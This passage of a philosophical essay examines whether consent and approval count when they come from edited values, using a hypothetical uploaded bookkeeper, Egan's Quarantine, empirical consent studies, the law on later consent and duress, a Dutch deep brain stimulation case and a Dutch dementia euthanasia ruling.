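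The obvious reply for Christman's defenders is that the second edit itself distorts Mara's reflection. I would expect anyone who watched the technician at work to agree. But they need to say what distortion is. If it means whatever impairs a person's reasoning, as exhaustion or terror can, then the second edit does not count, because Mara reasons as well as ever. If it means anything that leads a person to approve of what they would otherwise have rejected, then the friendly neighbours distorted the bigot's reflection too.

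A better answer is that an influence distorts reflection when it changes a person's reactions without engaging her judgement. This distinguishes the technician from the neighbours, who had to win the bigot over. But this answer relies mainly on Mele's idea about bypassing, and Mara's reaction then matters only if it arose in the right way. A defender of Christman can accept this and keep most of his view. In ordinary life nobody can rewrite people's reactions directly, so asking them how they feel about the sources of their values is still a good way to find out whether those values are theirs.

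Defenders might also appeal to life stories. Ann can explain how one thing led to another, while Mara's account has a gap between her refusal and her signature. But people build acceptable life stories around accidents, illnesses and sudden conversions, and Mara could say that a firm changed her and that she is glad it did. Whether she finds that story acceptable depends on her standards for a life story, which the technician can also edit. Any test that relies entirely on the edited mind's own verdict has the same problem.

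### A loyalty that survives the truth

Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992) takes this idea to its conclusion. Its narrator, Nick Stavrianos, is a private investigator in a future where people buy "mods", which rewire parts of the brain to add skills or change moods. While he searches for a missing woman, the organisation that took her catches him and installs a loyalty mod. From then on he is devoted to the Ensemble, the secret project the organisation serves.

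Nobody hides this from Nick. He remembers not caring about the Ensemble, he knows that he cares now only because of the mod, and he can describe what it does to his brain. Knowing this doesn't make him care any less. He could want the mod removed only if he cared more about something else, and the mod prevents that.

Knowing where a want came from does not change it by itself. The cinema audience who learned about the hidden advertisements could turn against their craving for ice cream because the advertisements had not changed their other values, such as not wanting to be tricked. Nick knows where his want came from, but he has no other value strong enough to turn him against it. The novel shows that we can imagine such a change in values without contradiction, though it cannot show that human brains would allow one.

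Later Nick meets other people with the same mod, who have thought hard about what it requires. They reason that the mod made them loyal to the Ensemble, but not to any particular description of it. The people who run the organisation lack the mod and spend their time on rivalries, so they can hardly be the authority on what the Ensemble really is. Only people incapable of disloyalty, they conclude, can be trusted to decide that. They then start to work against their masters with a clear conscience.

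Egan's characters use their own judgement to interpret and serve a commitment that they cannot question or change. A firm that wrote loyalty into an upload might get the same surprise. Mara might decide that the firm truly needs honest accounts, and report its directors to the tax office. She would be a much less convenient servant, but on Mele's view her loyalty would be no more autonomous than before.

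### What people say about consent

Premise 4, that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, rests largely on how the case strikes people. Philosophers have read many articles about brainwashing, so their reactions may be unusual. Experiments on how other people judge consent suggest how a jury might see Mara's case, though they can't settle the argument about Beth.

According to most philosophers, and in many areas of law, consent obtained by lying about something important is invalid. In *Commonsense Consent*, Roseanna Sommers (2020) found that most of the Americans she surveyed disagreed. In one of her scenarios, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank falsely tells her that he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. A hundred people rated how far she had consented, from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and only 12% gave a rating below the midpoint. They still rated Frank's behaviour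 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Sommers found a similar pattern for surgery, a police search, a research study and the sale of a house with termites, and again in a nationally representative sample of 231 people.

To test whether these people meant only that Ellen had said yes, Sommers asked 151 people about a woman who agrees to sex in one of three situations. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the sex was consensual. The average was 5.5 when the man had lied about being married, 3.9 when he had bought her drinks until she could hardly stand, and 3.2 when he had threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. The woman agreed in all three situations, so participants were clearly considering more than whether she had said yes.

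In another experiment, 101 people read about a surgeon who corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for a different operation. She has told him that she doesn't want the bunion corrected if she must pay for it herself, and he knows that she must. People rated her consent at 42 out of 100 when he lied about the insurance and she agreed, and at 8 when he told the truth, she refused, and he operated anyway. They also thought he deserved less punishment for the operation itself if he had lied to get her agreement.

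Some lies did count heavily against consent. When a man got into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and let her think he was her boyfriend, the average consent rating was only 26. Sommers then compared two kinds of lie in an experiment with 604 people. Some of them read about Brett, who volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants to help students learn. In one version, the professor lies about which part of Brett's body he will examine. In the other, he lies about whether the students will learn anything. People saw less consent in the first version because that lie changed the nature of the act, even though they recognised that the second lie mattered more to Brett.

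If people judged Mara in the same way, many would probably say that she consented even when the firm hid the edit from her. The firm told her the truth about the bookkeeping, the pay and the fact that she could not leave, and concealed only why she liked the idea. But the drinks scenario may be the closest to an edit, since there too someone acts on a person's brain to get a yes, and its ratings were much lower. The comparison is imperfect because drink also clouds judgement, while the edit left Mara's reasoning clear.

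*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) helps to separate these factors by distinguishing between lacking the capacity to decide autonomously and having it but failing to use it. In the first study, people read about someone who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. In one version he thinks it over carefully in light of his own values, in another he is fully able to do this but agrees without thinking about it, and in the last he is unable to do it. The second study gave the unreflective patients more specific faults, such as acting on impulse, following friends or trusting a superstition, and stated that surgery was the wrong choice for them. In the third study, Jessica is recovering in hospital when Sam asks if he may sell her precious bracelet, and she says yes.

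The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the person's consent was valid.

| Scenario | People | Able to decide autonomously, and did | Able, but did not | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or police search | 364 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with specific faults | 384 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In all three studies, ratings were lowest when the person lacked the capacity. Having the capacity but not using it made no clear difference in the surgery study. It lowered ratings only in the bracelet study, where some participants doubted that a woman just out of surgery was as clear-headed as the story claimed. These figures exclude people who failed checks on whether they had read the story properly. That removed about half of the bracelet sample, so its exact numbers deserve some caution. In the first study, the slightly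 higher rating for thoughtless consent disappears if everyone is included, but the drop for people who lacked the capacity remains.

The bracelet study also included Melanie, who buys the bracelet online without knowing its history. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81% of people said Melanie was the rightful owner. This fell to 57% when Jessica could have thought carefully but did not, and to 21% when heavy medication had left her unable to. People tended to think Sam was wrong to sell the bracelet when Jessica had agreed without thinking carefully, even though on average they judged her consent valid.

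They might well divide their judgements about Mara in the same way. She can weigh reasons, understand a contract and resist an impulse, so they might decide that she consented but still condemn the firm for editing her. By the same reasoning, a second firm that hired her without knowing about the edit might have a claim to her work.

But it isn't obvious which column of the table Mara belongs in. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers counted both the ability to reason and the ability to be true to oneself as parts of the capacity for autonomy. If edited Mara's values are her own, she has the second ability and used it on Friday. If they are not, she may be unable to decide by her own values on this one subject, because the technician removed the ones she would have used. Choosing between these descriptions requires taking a side between structural and historical accounts. The researchers also set aside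 interference by other people to study the consenter's own capacities, and they expected coercion to invalidate consent even when those capacities were intact.

They also left open whether people think anyone can validly agree to slavery. They mention experiments by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who found in 2016 that people think a being is harder to own the more autonomous it is, but somewhat easier to own if it agrees. This is at best a hint about how people would judge Mara's contract.

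Even if someone ran the missing experiment and most people said her consent was valid, that would not settle whether it was. Sommers herself warns that such questions "cannot be resolved by survey data", because a community's moral views can be mistaken. A poll of white Louisianans in 1851 would not have shown that slavery was just. In Sommers's study, the people who judged Brett's case relied on a shared idea of what matters in a medical examination, although Brett's own priorities were different. If consent is supposed to let people decide by their own priorities, this common way of judging it serves them badly. Respondents were also divided, with between an eighth and a half taking the other side, depending on the scenario.

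Ordinary judgement should carry some weight. The abstract of a seminar at Oxford Population Health defends the view that the ordinary concept of consent is relevant to ethical theory. People give and receive permission every day, and a theory that few of them could recognise would be of little use to them. Mele's argument would also look weaker if hardly anyone outside philosophy thought that Beth had lost anything, because it would depend on a reaction that few people have. But counting opinions could not replace the argument. Frankfurt and Mele could agree on every fact about Beth, including what the brainwashers did and how she felt the next morning, and still disagree about whether her new life was her own.

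## The forced conversion: approval given after the change

Even if Frankfurt is right and Beth's new devotion to philosophy is fully her own, the dean might still have had no right to give it to her. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people being forced through a psychological process that converts them to a religious or philosophical view they reject. In time they come to hold the new view conscientiously. Rawls accepted that their new belief is sincere but still held that nobody may put them through the process.

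In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) illustrates the problem with a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy to change her philosophical beliefs. If we ask why he may do this, he says that she will be glad he did. If we ask why she will be glad, he can only say that he will have given her the therapy. He has told us what will cause her approval, but he hasn't given a reason for the therapy.

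Rawls also set a condition for acting against someone's wishes for their own good. According to the philosopher Rosemary Carter in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), the act must fit the person's permanent aims and preferences or, if nobody knows these, the primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever else they want. A believer's faith is usually among her most permanent aims, so converting her by force fails the condition.

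A converter could reply that her new faith will be just as permanent. But the same process could turn a Catholic into a Protestant and a Protestant into a Catholic, and each would later approve. If later approval were enough, both conversions would be permissible, and so would converting them both back a year later. Because approval would follow any conversion, it can't show that a particular one was justified.

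People often defend an imposed act by saying the other person will be grateful. Rawls's case rules out this defence when it relies only on gratitude that the act itself produced. So when Mara learns about the edit and says she is glad of it, the firm can't cite her gladness as its reason for editing her.

Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. If the psychiatrist implants the approval, that approval justifies nothing. But the therapy might lead the patient to develop new values over the years, and she might then approve of the therapy for reasons she can defend. Howard points out that all our values have causes, and that parents shape their children's values without asking. This is a good defence of parents, who have to make choices for someone who can't yet make them, but a weaker defence of the psychiatrist, because his patient already had a considered view and had told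 him no.

### Carter's rule

Carter tried to say exactly when later consent counts. She was writing about paternalism, which she defined as coercive interference whose main purpose is to protect or promote the welfare of the person interfered with. She held that it is justified when that person has given up the right not to be interfered with. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the ways in which someone can do this:

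1. Before the interference, she explicitly consents to it.
2. After the interference, she explicitly consents to it, or is disposed to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information.

Carter added the restriction that the interference must not itself cause the later consent (Phipps-Morgan 2012, *Autonomy and Paternalism*). A person's agreement doesn't count if whoever interfered got it by brainwashing her, distorting her desires or beliefs, or withholding important facts from her.

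Without this restriction, the rule would favor the firm far too much. Even if the firm never told Mara about the edit, it could say that she was disposed to consent if she learned of it, and her reaction in the case where she is told suggests that this is true. The restriction rules out this argument because the edit produced the disposition.

The edit also falls outside Carter's definition of paternalism, because the firm made it to get free bookkeeping. If a kinder owner edited an upload purely to make her happy, the edit would be paternalistic, but the restriction would still prevent her later thanks from counting as consent.

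Some philosophers reject later consent altogether. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that if someone steals your property and you later approve, your approval can't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson adds that a right to refuse would protect people badly if they had to wait to see whether they later approved. Phipps-Morgan objects that later consent does not yet exist when the interferer acts, while the person can already state her refusal.

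Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consent before an act and consent after it involve the same attitude. For Chwang, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft that Chwang had not wanted the student to cite. Chwang had no complaint, and told the student afterward that he didn't mind.

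Gratitude for a change is different from consent to it, though critics and defenders of later consent have often confused the two. In Chwang's example, thugs knock out a traveller, who therefore misses a plane that then explodes. The traveller can be glad that he missed the plane and still demand compensation from the thugs. Mara could likewise enjoy her new life and still sue the firm for the edit. If she decides not to sue, however, the firm has to show that the edit did not cause that decision.

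Chwang agrees with Carter that brainwashing invalidates later consent, because it bypasses the person's rational processes, and adds that it invalidates advance consent for the same reason. He makes an exception for sex, where a person's refusal at the time outweighs consent given before or after. Rewriting someone's values seems at least as intimate as sex, so even a defender of later consent has grounds to conclude that Mara's refusal on Monday made it wrong for the firm to edit her.

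### Lessons, medicine and heroin

Read literally, Carter's restriction excludes too much. If a stranger pulls you back from an unsafe bridge and you thank him, his interference is a cause of your consent, because you would otherwise be dead. That is no reason to discount your thanks. The restriction has to rule out some ways of causing approval and allow others, and several hard cases help to show which.

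A girl hates her piano lessons, but her parents make her continue. At twenty she loves music and is glad they did. The lessons caused her approval, since without them she would not know what she had gained. Gerald Dworkin, an early defender of later consent, called such parenting a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom. Parents can lose that wager, and plenty of adults still resent their piano lessons. Someone editing an uploaded mind can't lose it, because they can write in the gratitude along with the skill.

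Education can also come close to brainwashing. Chwang mentions sects that impose harsh restrictions on children while teaching them values that will later lead them to approve of the restrictions. He admits that ordinary parents do something similar. Children rarely have settled opinions to override, so we have to judge a sect by how it taught them and whether they ever had the means to disagree, rather than by what they thought before.

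A man with psychosis believes that his sister is poisoning him and that his medicine is part of the plot. Doctors treat him against his will. A month later the delusion has gone, and he says the doctors were right to treat him. The treatment caused this approval, but it did so by removing a false belief that had stopped him from judging his situation. He approves because he cares about his sister and his job, as he did before he fell ill. He could also use his recovered judgement to criticise the doctors, perhaps for holding him down when they could have waited. Some patients stay angry about forced treatment after they recover.

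But if the drug had also made him docile and thankful, we could learn little from his thanks, even if it had cured his delusion too. Real drugs can both clear a person's mind and dull it, so a doctor may not be sure how much to trust a patient's gratitude.

Addiction is harder still. If a heroin user has wanted to quit for years, treatment that ends his craving lets him act on a wish he already had, and that wish supports his later approval. But another user might be content with the drug, like Frankfurt's willing addict. If a clinic removes his craving against his will and he is glad afterwards, the treatment may have freed him to see what heroin was doing to his life. Or he may value heroin less simply because he no longer craves it, and would have stayed content if left alone. Carter's restriction does not settle this, because the drug may have distorted his earlier opinion as much as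 the treatment shaped his later one. Still, a clinic that only removed the craving and let him draw his own conclusions would have a better claim to his approval than one that also implanted a horror of drugs.

These cases suggest two tests for a change that someone later approves of. The first is whether the change removed an obstacle to judgement, such as a delusion, or supplied something judgement requires, such as experience of music. The second is whether the person could have used her improved judgement to condemn the change if it had been bad for her. A change that passes both tests enabled her approval. If she would have approved however bad the change was for her, the change manufactured her approval.

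It does not matter that a good treatment makes approval predictable. If a stranger pulls someone back from a broken bridge, that person will almost certainly be grateful, because nearly everyone wants to live. The same person would complain if the bridge were sound and the stranger broke their arm pulling them off it.

The edit gave Mara no ability she had lacked. She understood the contract as well on Monday as on Friday, and no delusion or craving kept her from judging it. Nor could she have condemned the edit afterwards, because the technician could have adjusted her reaction until she approved. If the firm had wanted her to clean virtual drains for ever, it could have made her grateful for that instead. A doctor who treats psychosis can point to a failure of reasoning, or to what the patient cared about before he fell ill. The firm could point only to Mara's refusal, even if it called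 refusing to serve an illness, as Cartwright did about slaves who ran away.

### Gladness as evidence

Even if nobody tampers with a person's judgement, her later gladness may not show that an act was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a principle that would support relying on such gladness. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

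Harman argues that this is false. A fourteen-year-old considering conceiving a child can predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. That gladness will be reasonable, even if she comes to think her life would have gone much better if she had waited. But she doesn't love him yet, because he doesn't exist, and her future love gives her no good reason to conceive now. Her later gladness depends on an attachment she will form only if she conceives.

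In Harman's other main example, which is more controversial, parents decide not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Twenty years later they are glad, because deafness has helped to make their son the person they love. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable but that they should have chosen the implant, since she believes it is worse to be deaf. Howard rejects that belief, as many deaf people do. The objection to the principle holds without it. If the parents had chosen the implant, they would have come to love the hearing man their son became, so their later love for him cannot show which choice was right.

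Being more strongly glad about a choice afterward doesn't show that it was the better one either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely cope. If she has a fifth, she and the other four will be considerably worse off, but she will love the child and find it unbearable to think of him not existing. If she decides against it, she will feel only mildly satisfied that she was prudent. Her stronger gladness at having the child would come from love, and it does not make having him the better choice.

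Harman thinks that if you expect to be glad tomorrow that you worked tonight, you usually have a good reason to think you should work, because the benefits of working are what will make you glad. She lists some cases where this reasoning fails: the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person you would otherwise have become. One of her examples is a drug that would warp her perceptions so that she made disastrous choices and was delighted with them.

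Mara's gladness is even weaker evidence than the teenage mother's. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a technician writes approval into an upload's file, the upload is equally likely to approve whether the edit was good or bad for her, so her approval shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the edit. The same would be true if a thousand bookkeepers edited this way all recommended the procedure.

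Time could give Mara better reasons to be glad. Suppose that after ten years she is close friends with another upload, whom she met through the ledgers. She can't honestly wish that the firm had let her go on Monday, because then they would never have met. On Harman's view, this preference could be reasonable, and a critic need not call her deluded. But it would not show that the edit was right, just as a mother's love for her child does not show that she should have conceived at fourteen.

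Howard proposes comparing the attitudes that would follow from each option. She uses the journalist A. J. Liebling's story of an old circus clown whose father broke his legs to make him walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. A father considering the same could predict his son's thanks, but he should also see that broken legs would leave the boy with few other careers, so the thanks might only be a way of coping. If the father left him alone, the boy would be glad of that too, and there would be no similar reason to doubt his gladness. The comparison favours leaving his legs alone.

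A similar comparison counts against the firm. Edited Mara is glad of the edit, but unedited Mara would have been glad to escape it, and nobody had tampered with her ability to say so. But Howard's method is meant for people with the authority to choose for someone else. The firm had no such authority over Mara, a competent bookkeeper, so it shouldn't have been comparing her possible futures at all.

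### When the pressure stops

In common-law countries, a contract that someone signs under duress, meaning illegitimate pressure that leaves them no reasonable alternative, is usually voidable. The victim may later cancel it or affirm it. But she can affirm it only once the duress has ended, because until then the same pressure could be making her affirm it.

In *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded ten per cent more for a tanker it was already building. The buyers paid because they had promised the ship to a customer and could not risk a delay. They took delivery in November 1974 and did not ask for the extra money back until the following July. The English judge found that the yard had used economic duress, but held that the buyers had affirmed the new price by waiting months after the danger was over.

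A threat does not change what the victim wants, so an older case about influence is closer to Mara's. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and given its superior almost everything she owned. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. She left in 1879 but did not sue for the remaining money until 1885. The Court of Appeal agreed that undue influence had affected her gifts, but the majority rejected her claim because she had waited too long after leaving. Had she stayed, years of contented obedience would not have confirmed the gifts in the same way.

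By the same reasoning, Mara does not affirm the contract by working happily at her desk. But it isn't clear what would count as her leaving. A court could move her file to a computer the firm does not control, give her an independent lawyer, and guarantee that nobody will edit her again. That would end any threat from the firm, but the edit would still be in her file.

The law requires duress to end before a confirmation counts, so that the person can safely express any wishes they had suppressed. The shipowners wanted their money back all along, and could safely say so once they had the ship. The firm could argue that Mara's duress has also ended if she confirms the contract on Saturday with her own lawyer beside her, because the edit took only a moment and no one has pressured her since. But the firm removed her wish to refuse, so she has no suppressed wish to express, and her confirmation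 would only express the preference the technician wrote on Monday.

One could say instead that the duress lasts as long as the edit does. Mara could then never affirm the contract, which seems right. But if the same standard governed every agreement the edit influenced, she also couldn't validly take a well-paid bookkeeping job with another firm, which seems needlessly hard on her. Reversing the edit would end its influence, but it would mean altering her mind again over her objection. The person who then affirmed or cancelled the contract would have Monday's values and would almost certainly cancel it.

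As a compromise, a court could suspend the contract for a year, pay her to do whatever she liked, and then see whether she still wanted the contract. If she came to dislike it, the court would have good reason to cancel it. If she still wanted it, the court would have learned much less, because the effects of a thorough edit would last through the year. However, she might have found reasons during that year that did not come from the technician, and a judge could ask her about them.

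### Yesterday's edit and tomorrow's work

Mara may approve of what the firm did to her on Monday, and she may separately agree to do its accounts tomorrow. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* makes a similar distinction about a man whom a rescuer stops from crossing an unsafe bridge. Even if the man later condemns the rescue, the rescuer did no wrong, provided that he did not know the man would object. But the man's objection means that the rescuer may not stop him a second time.

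Mara's opinions came in the reverse order, since she refused before the edit and approved afterwards. Her approval cannot make the edit permissible, because the edit produced that approval, and it came too late to guide the technician, who knew she had refused. She may forgive the firm, but forgiveness implies that the firm wronged her.

Mara agrees to tomorrow's work before it happens, so her agreement comes in time. But it still comes from the edit, and for Chwang that is enough to invalidate it. He holds that if you brainwash someone into agreeing to something, you may not then do it. On his view, the firm may not rely on Mara's agreement for even one day's work.

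There is also a case for accepting what a forcibly converted person offers. Suppose a church uses Rawls's process on an unwilling man, who then comes to services every Sunday and offers to sweep the building. Barring him from services would be cruel, because this is now his faith and he has no other. Never accepting his help might also injure him a second time, since he would lose an ordinary adult's power to offer it because of what someone else did to him. Yet the church would be getting free labour from a man it converted by force. Another church that knew nothing about the conversion could accept his help with a clearer conscience.

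Mara could lose the same power. If nobody may ever accept her agreement to keep books, she has less control over her life than any other adult. If the firm may accept it on the original terms, the firm keeps everything it edited her to get. Perhaps her agreement permits the firm to let her work, but doesn't permit it to keep her wages. She would say she doesn't want them, but the firm could hold the money in her name in case she changed her mind.

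The length of the agreement matters too. If she agreed afresh each morning, each agreement would still come from the same edit, but she could stop the next day if her wants changed. The contract she signed on Friday would hold her to the work even if they did.

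## Two Dutch patients: which state of mind decides

Mara refused the contract on Monday and signed it on Friday, so anyone who wants to respect her wishes has to choose which decision to follow. Doctors sometimes face a similar choice when an illness or a treatment has changed what a patient wants. In two Dutch cases, doctors followed a decision the patient had made in one mental state about what should happen in another.

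### A decision with the current off

Deep brain stimulation can relieve the symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-driven stimulator in the chest, which doctors can adjust or switch off through the skin. The electrodes often go into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after such an operation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. The stimulation was causing the mania, a mood stabiliser did not help, and he was no longer competent to make decisions. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he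 was bedridden. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) adds that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as the disease advanced.

He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical review, the doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and was then legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital, as he wished. He had agreed in advance to live somewhere he would not be free to leave, so his case is closer to Mara's than most medical decisions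 are.

The doctors needed to ask the man when he could understand and compare both options, which he could do only with the current off. They did not have to decide which of the two states was the real him. Someone in a raised mood may not know that anything has changed. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two Parkinson's patients who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, after the operation. Neither complained of side effects, but their families reported the harmful behaviour. It went away when doctors changed the settings.

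But the untreated state is not always the one to trust. If a man with psychosis can weigh his options only while on medication, doctors should ask him about it while he is taking it. Doctors asked the Parkinson's patient with the current off because he was competent then, and that just happened to be the state in which nobody was altering his brain.

### What his choice assumed

Trusting his decision meant assuming that it wasn't simply a result of his misery. The philosopher Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, considers whether being unable to move had left the man too desperate to think clearly. He finds no obvious sign of this, and adds that even a depressed or desperate patient can often understand a decision well enough to make it. Other people would have chosen differently. Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth for many years, refused anything stronger than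 aspirin until near the end because he wanted to keep thinking clearly. Since reasonable people disagree about such a trade-off, it makes sense to ask the patient what he wants instead of working out what would be best for him.

The decision also assumed that the patient, while confined to bed, could decide for the manic person he would be on the ward. Glannon thinks mania might disrupt a person's life story so badly that they seem to become someone else. But this patient could probably still remember being unable to move, and could feel the relief, so it makes sense to say that he benefited from his own choice. He was also better placed than most people who decide about a future state of mind, because he had already been manic and didn't have to imagine it.

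The hardest assumption is that a person may choose a state in which he can no longer change his mind. Glannon compares the choice to an advance directive, a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat them if they lose competence. He notes that this case differs because the man lost his competence at once, not over years, and could regain it whenever someone switched off the stimulator. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had a duty to offer to switch it off later and ask him again. If the man competently refused these future checks too, Glannon would respect that. This is hard to accept without reservation, since nobody knows when he refuses the checks how he will feel about the ward after five years.

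The man would probably have made the same choice with the current on, since a manic patient who can walk is unlikely to ask to go back to bed. If so, asking him with the current off didn't change where he lived, but it gave the doctors permission they could rely on.

Felicitas Kraemer thinks his choice had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, or being oneself. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds this somewhat speculative because Kraemer's conclusions depend on one patient's testimony. Richter also thinks it is hard to say in general whether doctors should seek consent during stimulation or with it off. The Dutch doctors' reason for seeking consent with it off would not have applied to a patient who was competent in both states but gave a different answer in each.

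### How often stimulation changes people

One dramatic case shows that stimulation can transform someone, but there is no reliable figure for how often it does. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review from 2024, lists depression, mania or hypomania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality as the most common disorders. It describes these effects as poorly understood, and some of the studies it covers suggest that stimulation may even improve impulse control. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, calls the findings on psychiatric effects ambiguous and notes that large studies from experienced centres tend to report milder effects.

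Trial results are hard to translate into a rate of personality change. Glannon cites a trial of subthalamic stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which 18 patients had 15 severe adverse effects between them, including a brain haemorrhage and two infections. The main psychiatric effect was hypomania, which went away after adjustment. A trial can count such events, but a wife who says her husband has become a stranger may be describing a change that no symptom scale measures.

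For *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles. They found that theoretical papers about personality changes had multiplied while first-hand studies remained scarce. They still took seriously the changes that patients reported and called for better ways to measure them. In a 2017 article, Leentjens and colleagues warned that new psychiatric uses of stimulation often rely on single case reports and small series. They supported a central register of all patients because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

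The same article argues that a change in someone's character or view of themselves is not bad in itself, since divorce and widowhood also bring such changes. On this view, the ethical question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. It makes sense to ask most patients this, but edited Mara's answer would be poor evidence, because a technician can make any change feel liberating. The edit was meant to change her values, whereas the Parkinson's patient's mania was an unwanted side effect that his doctors had tried to remove.

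### The woman in the nursing home

The other Dutch patient could not return to an earlier state of mind to confirm her decision. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes how a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease in 2016. Her mother had developed dementia fairly young and spent many years in a nursing home, and she was determined to avoid the same end. Shortly after her own diagnosis, four years before her death, she signed a written request for euthanasia. She wanted it once she could no longer live at home with her husband, but while she was "still somewhat competent".

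In January 2015 she changed the wording, writing that she wanted euthanasia when *she* thought the time was right and that it should happen at her request. Over the following year she told her general practitioner several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but she never asked him to carry it out. At home she often said she wanted to die, but always added that she did not want to die yet. She probably lost the competence to decide about euthanasia during that year.

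After the woman entered the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on her written request. She missed him badly, but she had better moments, and one doctor thought she seemed cheerful. The geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she replied that things were not that bad yet. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. On the day of the euthanasia, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee, which her husband and daughter knew about. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. She later woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped to hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

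Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets the requirements of due care. These include a voluntary and well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. The committee that reviewed the case thought that the two versions of the request contradicted each other and that the doctor should therefore have erred on the side of caution. It also thought she should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning.

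Prosecutors then charged the doctor with ending a life on request or, failing that, with murder, though they asked the court not to punish her. It was the first prosecution since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The district court cleared her. It held that the written request would have been pointless if the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment herself. It also held that the doctor did not have to check the request with a patient who could no longer understand the question.

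### What the Supreme Court allowed

On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that decision and, in a separate ruling, quashed the disciplinary warning. The court held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will, if the doctor meets all the legal requirements. The request must ask specifically for euthanasia in that situation. A doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient meant, and may sedate her beforehand if she is likely to behave unpredictably.

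The court limited the earlier decision's authority. The patient must be suffering unbearably now, and the doctor should consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one. The patient's behaviour or words can also rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described in her request. But Buijsen explains that once she can no longer form a will on the subject, a doctor need not automatically treat her objections as a withdrawal. They count mainly as evidence of how she is doing. A patient's contentment might therefore rule out euthanasia even though she can no longer revoke her request. The law gives no one a right to euthanasia, so a doctor may always decline.

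Buijsen thinks the court argued its case badly. It relied on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and never mentioned fundamental rights, although European human rights law requires states to protect vulnerable people from dying without a free and informed decision. He also points out that much depends on a few words in the statute. If those words are read literally, only a patient in a deep coma is unable to express her will. The geriatrician, by contrast, had said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had told her not to.

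Such cases remain rare. According to RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch review committees, doctors reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia in 2025, of which 499 involved dementia. In 492 of those, the patient was still competent to make the request. The committees assessed 11 cases that year in which a written request had replaced a spoken one, including four that doctors had reported in 2024. Den Hartogh (2024) counts 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 9 cases involving advanced dementia in the years 2018 to 2023. The numbers rose after the ruling, but they are so small that they are weak evidence that the ruling was the cause.

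### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about paternalism) gave the best-known argument for following such requests. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he starts by asking why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best, but he rejects it because we let people smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, so that each can be "what he has made himself".

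This gives people a reason to decide, while they still can, how they should be treated if they develop dementia. Someone who refuses to have their life prolonged in that condition is judging what kind of life they want to have led. If doctors followed such decisions only when the patient still agreed, people would lose control over the end of the life they had tried to shape. Dworkin calls the authority of these earlier decisions precedent autonomy.

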